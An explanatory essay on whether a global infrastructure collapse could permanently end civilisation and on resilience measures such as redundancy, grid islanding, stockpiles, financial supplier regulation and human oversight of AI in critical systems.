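In a 2020 essay, Luisa Rodriguez asked whether a collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to extinction. By collapse she means that nearly all the world's food, water, power, transport, communications and government systems produce little or nothing for more than six months. She considers three disasters:

| Deaths at the start | Other damage | Her view of extinction within about a generation |
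|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Infrastructure and climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | Infrastructure and climate | Fairly unlikely |

She first argues that survivors could live on the supplies left behind. The stocks in shops, warehouses and fuel tanks would last billions of people only a few months to a year, but they could support a much smaller population for up to a decade. During this "grace period", people who had never farmed could learn how from books and from those who had. They would also have knives, matches, plastic sheets and bottles, which would make survival much easier than it was for early humans.

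She also argues that scattered groups are unlikely to all die out. Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all 800 die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 45%.

As with duplicate machine parts, the result depends heavily on the groups' risks being independent. If there is a 5% chance that a new disease or a long winter kills every group, the risk of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared dangers would make her figures too low, but argues that few dangers would hit everyone equally hard, since even a severe nuclear winter would cool the southern hemisphere much less than the northern.

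Readers raised further objections in the comments. One pointed out that petrol goes bad within months, which would shorten the grace period for anything with an engine. Another argued that survivors might scavenge instead of learning to produce things, which would reward armed gangs and leave a shrinking economy. Others thought she had overestimated the risk. One noted that the 800 million survivors in her second case would be as many people as were alive in 1750 and would know far more about farming.

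A more important objection is that a collapse could kill billions of people without causing extinction. In Rodriguez's first case, four billion people survive the initial disaster. If civilisation then collapsed, she expects violent competition for supplies to reduce them to between 10 million and 100 million. At least 97% of the survivors would die, even though she considers extinction exceedingly unlikely in this case. The size of that drop is a guess, and she spent only an hour or two on the section about conflict. She notes that people usually cooperate after disasters, but doubts that they would if no help were coming. She also cites an estimate that subsistence farming might support up to three billion people. The number of deaths would therefore depend heavily on whether people shared food and reorganised farming quickly.

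80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* says Rodriguez may have spent more time than anyone else on whether a global catastrophe would kill everyone. The case that humanity would survive is strong because so few people would need to live through the catastrophe. Forecasts of what survivors' lives would be like are based on much less research.

Survivors might also fail to rebuild, a question Rodriguez left for later work. They could take metal from ruined cities instead of mining it, and they would know that electricity, vaccines and radio were possible. Fuel would be harder to get. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that enough coal remains near the surface for a second industrial revolution, but that people could use it up if they keep burning it. Wood, rivers and wind could replace some of the coal,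 though growth would probably be slower.

### What "permanent" would take

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that shared AI systems in power, finance or transport could lead to common-cause failures and cascades. But they argue that even a widespread failure isn't existential by itself, and that anyone who says it is must explain how it leads to extinction, a permanent loss of the capacity for a viable civilisation, or a permanent loss of people's influence over their future.

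Permanence needs its own explanation because a long delay isn't enough. A society that hasn't recovered after 200 years might recover after 300. Recovery also doesn't have to bring back today's institutions and machines, as long as people regain enough capacity for a viable future. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the risk into two parts:

existential risk = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, E is any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three if the catastrophe happens. The last term covers outcomes that don't involve such a catastrophe. For example, without any outage, people might gradually hand decisions to AI until they can't take them back.

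Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening this century, and Q is 95%. The existential risk from catastrophes is then 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. If better backups prevent most of the milder catastrophes, the 2% might fall to 0.6% while the existential risk stays at 0.1%. Q would then drop to 83%, because a larger share of the remaining catastrophes would be existential. The backups would still be well worth having, but they wouldn't reduce the risk of permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki provide no estimates of their own, but they show which claims need separate evidence.

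Manheim's hypothesis only partly meets this test. If by "complete collapse" he means roughly what Rodriguez means by collapse, such a collapse would almost certainly be a global catastrophe. His argument for permanence relies on path dependence, which explains why survivors might be unable to restart a chip factory or a satellite network, but not why they could never build mills, telegraphs and eventually a different kind of grid.

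The latent risks that Arnscheidt and colleagues describe could be part of the missing explanation, if fuel shortages or small populations would prevent a recovery. Repeated collapse is another possibility. If civilisation has a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse, its chance of recovering from 20 in a row is about 12%. A world that kept rebuilding the same fragile systems could therefore suffer a permanent loss, even though any single collapse would probably be temporary. Manheim doesn't make this argument, and it would fail if survivors learned to build sturdier systems.

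### What a short record can rule out

The commercial internet is about 30 years old, and no infrastructure failure in that time has come close to a global catastrophe. The table shows how likely 30 years without such a catastrophe would be if the yearly chance of one had stayed constant.

| True yearly chance | Chance of 30 years without one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 3% | 40% |
| 1% | 74% |
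| 0.1% | 97% |

The record makes a yearly chance of 10% or more hard to believe, but it barely helps distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. Over a century, a 1% yearly chance would give a 63% risk of catastrophe, and a 0.1% chance would give about 10%. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe in systems that stayed much the same, and these systems haven't stayed much the same for even ten years.

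Counting failures instead of years gives more information. If 1,000 sizeable failures have happened and none became a global catastrophe, the chance that a typical one does so is probably below 0.3%. This estimate is much less reliable for failures in conditions that the record doesn't include, such as a software failure in the middle of a major war.

Researchers can also extrapolate from the sizes of past failures, but the result depends on how much rarer larger failures are. Suppose a failure that seriously affects 50 million people happens once every ten years. If failures ten times larger are ten times rarer, one that affects five billion people will happen about once in 1,000 years. If they are instead 100 times rarer, it will happen about once in 100,000 years. Thirty years of data would include about three failures affecting 50 million people and probably none of the larger ones, which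 isn't enough to determine which pattern is right. Both calculations may also be wrong, because a blackout can't spread between grids that aren't connected. A failure affecting five billion people would need a shared cause, such as a solar storm or a common software fault, and researchers can learn little about how often those happen by counting ordinary blackouts.

Near misses contain information that a count of disasters leaves out. The Texas grid came close to a total blackout in February 2021, and officials said afterwards that such a blackout could have lasted for weeks. In a count of global catastrophes, that night is no different from one when nothing went wrong.

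## What would make societies less exposed?

Nobody can say how likely a global infrastructure catastrophe is, but many measures that would reduce the risk also help in ordinary failures. A hospital's own water tank helps in a three-day power cut as well as a three-month one. Measures can reduce the number of services that share a dependency, slow the spread of failures, lengthen the time people can manage without a service, or restore it sooner.

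In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues divide protections against AI misuse into those that avoid it, defend against it or remedy its effects. They count redundant infrastructure and rapid repair plans as remedies because these limit the damage after an attack has succeeded. Most measures against infrastructure failure are remedies in this sense, so a government can choose them without predicting which hazard will strike.

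### Fewer shared dependencies

A service is safer with a second source that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. This is expensive, because two different systems need two sets of spare parts, contracts and trained staff. It is also hard to tell whether the two systems share a weakness. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities independently write 27 programs to the same specification. Some parts of the problem were hard for everyone, so in a million tests, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

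A backup that works on a different principle gives better protection than a second version of the same system. A phone company that depends on GPS for its time signal could add a receiver for Galileo, Europe's satellite system. That would help if GPS had a software fault, but both signals are faint and come from orbit, so one jammer could drown out both. A good atomic clock in the company's own building could keep its masts synchronised for days without either signal.

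### Slower spread

Operators can stop a grid failure from spreading by splitting the grid into islands that each balance their own supply and demand. Europe's grid split by accident on 8 January 2021, after a switch opened in an overloaded Croatian substation and other lines failed in turn. The split left the north-west about 6,000 megawatts short and the south-east with a similar surplus. Operators in France and Italy cut off large industrial customers that had agreed in advance to be disconnected. Grid operators reconnected the two parts about an hour later, and few households lost power.

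Planned islands let engineers choose where the grid splits, but each island needs power stations or batteries that can set the frequency themselves instead of following the rest of the grid. It also has to balance its own supply and demand within seconds. If a region uses 1,000 megawatts and generates 700, it has to cut off 30% of its demand when it separates. Engineers have to pay for the equipment and test it, and the region gives up outside help just when it may need it.

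The timing of a separation also matters. When the Spanish and Portuguese power grids separated from France's in 2025, the voltage was already out of control, so they collapsed anyway.

### Longer tolerance of interruption

Switzerland requires companies that import or sell basic goods to hold several months' supply of staple foods, fuels and some medicines. Its supply office has put the cost at a little over ten francs per resident a year, which people pay through slightly higher prices. The scheme is cheap partly because companies keep selling the old stock and replacing it, so little goes to waste.

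Stocks of things nobody normally uses are harder to justify. Between 2006 and 2013 Britain spent £424 million stockpiling the flu drug Tamiflu. A later review of the trials found that it shortened symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

Cash is a cheap fallback for households. In 2025 the Dutch central bank advised people to keep €70 per adult and €30 per child at home, enough for about three days. A family of two adults and two children would need €200, which it could still spend later. But cash is useful only if shops accept it, have change and can open their tills without power. When few customers pay in cash on normal days, shops and banks have little reason to stay equipped to handle it. Sweden's central bank has therefore also pushed for card terminals that can store payments for food, medicine and fuel while the network is down.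 The shop or the bank then bears the risk that a customer's account is empty.

A battery radio costs little as well, and one transmitter with a generator can reach a whole region after the phone masts have failed. But people can't call for help on a radio, and old sets can become obsolete. Norway closed its national FM services in 2017, and FM radios can't receive the digital services that replaced them. Regulators can also require longer backup for the phone network. In 2020 California ordered mobile operators to keep 72 hours of backup power in areas at high risk of wildfire, compared with the two to eight hours that Portuguese masts had in 2025. Longer backup costs much more than a radio for every household, but it lets people call an ambulance.

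Manual operation can restore power quickly after a cyberattack. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours, although the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them.

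Keeping that ability costs less than losing it. If a utility has 20 engineers and each practises for two days a year, the total is 40 working days, or about a fifth of one full-time job. But drills can give false comfort. If a team practises in good weather, on a date announced weeks ahead, and can still look up phone numbers on the computer system, it has not tested much of what it would face in a real failure.

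Alternative foods are the most ambitious fallback. Researchers have proposed growing seaweed, making sugar from wood, and feeding natural gas to bacteria that produce protein. These would help most after a disaster that blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. The wood and gas methods need factories, so they would help little if electricity were lost. Preparing for that would mean having things like designs for ox-drawn tools, advice on planting beans, and ways to distribute both without the internet.

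David Denkenberger and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about $30 million would be well spent on preparing for a loss of industry. They used two models to compare this spending with spending on AI safety by how much each would improve humanity's long-term future. They were 88% confident in one model, and about 50% in the other, that even the last of the $30 million would do more than AI safety spending. One model drew partly on a poll of people at effective altruism conferences, and a co-author supplied the numbers for the other. Denkenberger also helped found ALLFED, which has a stake in the answer. The estimate is therefore useful as a rough budget but is weak evidence of the benefit.

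### Faster recovery

Repairs need spare parts, skilled people, and instructions that don't depend on the broken system. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. The outage also disabled many of the internal tools engineers would normally have used to fix it. Paper diagrams and a separate phone system would cost a company of any size very little.

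Large spare parts such as transformers cost far more. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security tested three transformers designed for quick replacement. Crews drove them from St Louis to Houston and had them working in a substation within a week, while a new conventional transformer can take years to arrive. If many grids adopted one standard design, a spare could go to any of them, but they would all share any flaw in the design.

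Companies can save money by sharing spares. Suppose ten grid companies each have a 5% chance of needing a spare transformer in a given year. If their needs are independent, three shared spares will fall short about once in 1,000 years and cost less than a third as much as buying one for each company. But if a solar storm destroys a transformer at eight of the companies, five of them will have no replacement.

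### Testing a whole sector at once

In a sector-wide stress test, every organisation works through the same imagined emergency to find out which services would fail. In 2014 the European Commission and 38 countries examined what would happen if Russian gas stopped for one month or six. They found that households could keep their supply if countries cooperated, but some countries would have much larger shortages if each acted alone. No single gas company could have reached that conclusion, because the answer depended on what its neighbours did.

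Something close to the tested scenario happened in 2022, when Russia cut off most of its pipeline gas to the European Union. Households kept their supply, helped by a mild winter and imports of liquefied gas. But European buyers outbid poorer countries for liquefied gas, and Pakistan and Bangladesh had power cuts. A test can miss harm outside the region or sector it covers.

In 2024 the European Central Bank tested how 109 banks would recover from a cyberattack that got past their defences and corrupted their main databases. All of them answered a questionnaire, and 28 also had to carry out a recovery exercise and show the results. This kind of test is more useful for checking whether each bank could recover alone than whether they could all recover together.

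For example, suppose ten banks have each arranged to move to the same backup data centre, which has room for three. Each bank passes its own test because no other bank is using the site that day. If a regional power cut hit all ten, seven would have no backup site. None of the banks can see the problem, since each knows only its own contract, but a regulator with copies of all ten contracts could easily find it.

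European financial regulators now have something close to that. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) says the authorities began by collecting the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. The registers cover only finance, so they don't show when a bank's cloud supplier also serves the local hospital and waterworks. They also depend on what suppliers disclose about their own subcontractors.

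### The rules now in force

The EU has separate rules for organisations that provide essential services and for the technology suppliers of financial firms. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers essential services in eleven sectors. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists these as energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. Those entities must assess their risks (including their dependence on other sectors), take measures to keep operating, and report serious disruptions within 24 hours. Most of these duties start ten months after the government notifies an entity, so many organisations won't have to comply until 2027. Banks and digital infrastructure are exempt from most of the duties because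 other EU laws impose similar ones.

One of those laws is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to test their systems, report incidents and manage their suppliers. It also lets regulators designate technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. The first annual report under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

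Britain's regime is similar. The Treasury designates "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee them. Tech Monitor reports that designated companies must run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents.

| | European Union (DORA) | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First designations | November 2025 | July 2026 |
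| Companies designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Cloud companies | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | The same four |
| Some of the others | IBM, SAP, Accenture, Equinix, Bloomberg, Deutsche Telekom | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |

The EU names in the table come from The Stack's *Europe designates 19 tech firms critical suppliers under DORA*. Britain added its second group of five on 17 November 2026, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

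The EU may extend direct oversight to AI developers next. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials said that dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, and DORA's joint oversight director, Marc Andries, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) adds that there is no timetable and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list. Existing oversight partly covers this gap, because banks can rent AI models through cloud companies that regulators already oversee, but it does not cover banks that buy directly from an AI developer.

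Direct oversight has limits even for designated companies. Britain's covers only the services that the financial system relies on. In the EU, the lead overseer can inspect a supplier, make recommendations, and fine it for refusing to cooperate. If the supplier rejects a recommendation, the overseer can say so publicly. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the service. But forcing hundreds of banks off Amazon's cloud at short notice could do as much damage as the outage the regulators wanted to prevent, so the threat isn't very credible. Most of the big suppliers are American, and WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* found risk managers unsure how far EU regulators could make foreign companies comply.

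### What the rules miss about AI

Both regimes ask mainly whether a service stays available and how soon it returns. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that an AI system can fail without going down, and calls this silent degradation. If a bank starts lending to a new kind of customer, its credit model still scores every application on time, but more of the scores are wrong. The same can happen if a supplier changes a model without warning.

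Suppose an AI system checks 100,000 payments a day, and its error rate rises from 1% to 3% for a month before anyone notices. It would make 60,000 extra mistakes without any downtime. A four-hour outage would delay about 17,000 payments, and the bank would have to report it if it was serious enough.

Shelby proposes setting limits on errors as well as downtime, and regularly testing the system with cases whose answers are already known. If the bank feeds in 200 such cases a day, it should expect two errors at the old rate and six at the new one. Six errors in one day could be bad luck, but 42 in a week instead of 14 almost certainly isn't. This check works even when the bank can't see inside the supplier's model. However, it will miss errors on kinds of payment that the test cases don't include, and such gaps are likely when customers' behaviour has changed.

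Shelby's second gap is the "fictional" fallback. Companies often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. That protection exists only if the people are still employed, know how to do the work and practise it often enough. Shelby therefore sorts AI systems by how important they are and whether the company could replace them or manage without them. A customer-service chatbot is a modest risk while the company keeps a staffed call centre. It becomes a serious risk if managers cut the call centre because the chatbot works well. A system that checks payments for signs of crime is a serious risk from the start if the company has scrapped the older rules-based software that the system replaced.

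The third gap is shared dependence. A company might use one AI supplier for its chatbot, its document checks and its office tools, and consider none of them critical. If the supplier failed, all three would stop at once, both there and at every other company that used the same supplier. Shelby thinks only regulators can see this shared dependence, which is a good argument for extending the registers and designations to AI developers.

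Shelby's framework is a proposal, and its three worked examples are stylised, so there is no evidence yet that companies using it cope better. But much of it needs no new law. British and EU rules already cover AI used in important financial services, and a regulator could now ask a bank to run for a day without its AI.

### How much authority to give AI

Sharma and Pursiainen consider AI that acts on infrastructure itself, such as drones that inspect power lines and software that balances a grid. They argue that AI trained on past data handles normal variation well but may behave unpredictably in a crisis unlike anything in that data. They therefore want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI's authority depends on the task:

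| Who decides | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|
| AI alone, within fixed safety limits | Balancing a grid in milliseconds, when people are too slow |
| AI, while a person watches and can take over | Steady operation, predicting which parts need maintenance |
| AI proposes, and a person must approve first | Restoring a service, reconfiguring a network |
| People set the goals and limits | Major failures, cyberwarfare, disaster recovery |

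One system may need to move between these arrangements as conditions change. In all of them, staff should be able to monitor the AI, interrupt it and take control early enough to make a difference. Fully automated systems should also include safety limits and fallbacks. Sharma and Pursiainen add that operators need substantial simulator training, because people also make worse decisions under stress.

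Their criteria include how complex a task is, how serious an error would be and how quickly someone must act. It would be useful to add whether the action can be undone. If an AI runs a pump too fast for ten minutes, it wastes some electricity and staff can turn the pump down, but if it opens a dam's floodgates, nobody can put the water back. Either order takes a second to give, but only the one to open the floodgates clearly needs a person's approval.

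Approval can also become a formality. An operator who has to approve 240 actions in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, with no breaks. After months in which the AI was nearly always right, most people would stop checking carefully. People who only watch the AI seem to have the same problem, like the pilots whose minds wandered under autopilot. It seems better to ask for approval rarely, on decisions that matter, and to have staff do some of the work themselves each week.

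The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

### Systems that no single country governs

Regulators can inspect a data centre in their own country, but not a canal in another. Kallenborn and Willis suggest that countries nominate their own globally critical infrastructure and that other countries accept or reject each nomination. This would partly get around countries' reluctance to disclose what they depend on. The United States, for example, might not want to reveal how much it depends on the Panama Canal, but it could support Panama's nomination without saying why. Panama would have a reason to apply because the status could bring money and technical help.

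Countries would have to agree on which infrastructure qualifies, which Kallenborn and Willis expect to be a political process. Host countries would have a reason to exaggerate the importance of their infrastructure, and a public list would help attackers choose targets. Kallenborn and Willis suggest that academics draft a first list from public information, so governments could respond to it without revealing their own lists.

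They also want each country to list its foreign dependencies in its national risk register and put one agency in charge of them, which in the US might be the State or Commerce Department. Countries could then share what they learn through the OECD, NATO or the G20. Development banks could pay for protection in poorer host countries.

Sovereignty is the main obstacle. In the 1956 dispute over the Suez Canal, 15 countries that used it proposed an association to protect their interests, but Egypt rejected the plan as an attempt to take back control. A host may also reasonably prefer to spend its budget on its own hospitals and roads. Foreign money makes protection more attractive, but donors will probably want to inspect what they paid for.

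Sharing the cost of protection is difficult because users benefit whether or not they pay. One solution is to charge for use. Under agreements made in 1956, Iceland and Denmark provide air traffic and weather services over part of the North Atlantic, and airlines pay a fee for each crossing. Canals already charge tolls, so a small surcharge could pay for better protection. Charging users wouldn't work for the GPS time signal, which American taxpayers fund and anyone with a receiver can pick up free.

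### The case against self-sufficiency

A country that produced everything at home would not depend on distant systems, but it would be exposed to every shock that hit it, with no outside supplies to draw on. The economists Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson found that in colonial India, a lack of rain was far less likely to cause famine in districts that the railway had reached, because food could arrive from elsewhere.

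The United States had a similar problem with infant formula in 2022. It made about 98% of its own supply, but production was concentrated in a few factories, and high tariffs and strict rules limited imports. In February one factory in Michigan closed after a contamination scare, and by May about 40% of products were out of stock across the country. The government then flew in formula from Europe.

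Suppose a country's harvest fails completely one year in ten. If it grows all its own food, it loses its whole supply in those years. If it buys a fifth of its food from each of five regions with the same risk, and their harvests are independent, it loses some of its supply in 41% of years but three-fifths or more in only 0.9%. This risk is much easier to manage because stocks can cover the small losses. If all five regions ship through one strait that closes in 2% of years, the chance of a large loss rises to about 2.8%, mostly because of the strait. The country should then look for a second route before it tries to grow more food at home.

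Some domestic production still makes sense for things people need within days and can't store, such as drinking water, emergency care and control of the grid. Countries at risk of war may also want to make some goods themselves, even when trade would be cheaper and usually safer.

### Extra parts and extra spending

Redundancy can also cause failures because, as Perrow pointed out, every safeguard is something else that can break. In 1966 the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor near Detroit partly melted when a metal plate that engineers had added late in the design for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Amazon's 2025 cloud failure began with an interaction between duplicate programs. This is a good reason to prefer simple backups that stay separate from the main system until someone needs them, such as a tank of water, which can leak but can't send a wrong instruction to the pumps.

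The other objection is that the money could do more good elsewhere. Some resilience is clearly worth buying, though. A 2019 World Bank report estimated that making new power, water and transport systems in low- and middle-income countries more resilient to natural hazards would add about 3% to their cost. Each extra dollar spent would bring $4 of benefits on average, for a net benefit of $4.2 trillion over the systems' lifetimes, and the spending paid off in 96% of the scenarios. These figures mostly cover floods, storms and earthquakes, which happen often enough for researchers to estimate the damage.

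Protection against rare failures is harder to judge. Suppose a reserve of spare equipment costs £20 million a year and would halve the damage from a failure that happens once in 200 years. If the failure would cost £3 billion, the reserve saves an average of £7.5 million a year and isn't worth buying. If it would cost £10 billion, the average saving is £25 million a year, which is more than the reserve costs. But health economists at the University of York estimated that England's health service gains a year of healthy life for about every £13,000 of extra spending, so spending the £20 million there instead could add about 1,500 such years annually.

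Nobody knows the frequency of such failures to within a factor of ten, so this kind of calculation rarely gives a clear answer. Water tanks, paper phone lists and days of practice at manual operation are cheap enough to be justified by the failures that happen every few years, but the main justification for a national reserve of large transformers is a disaster that may never happen.
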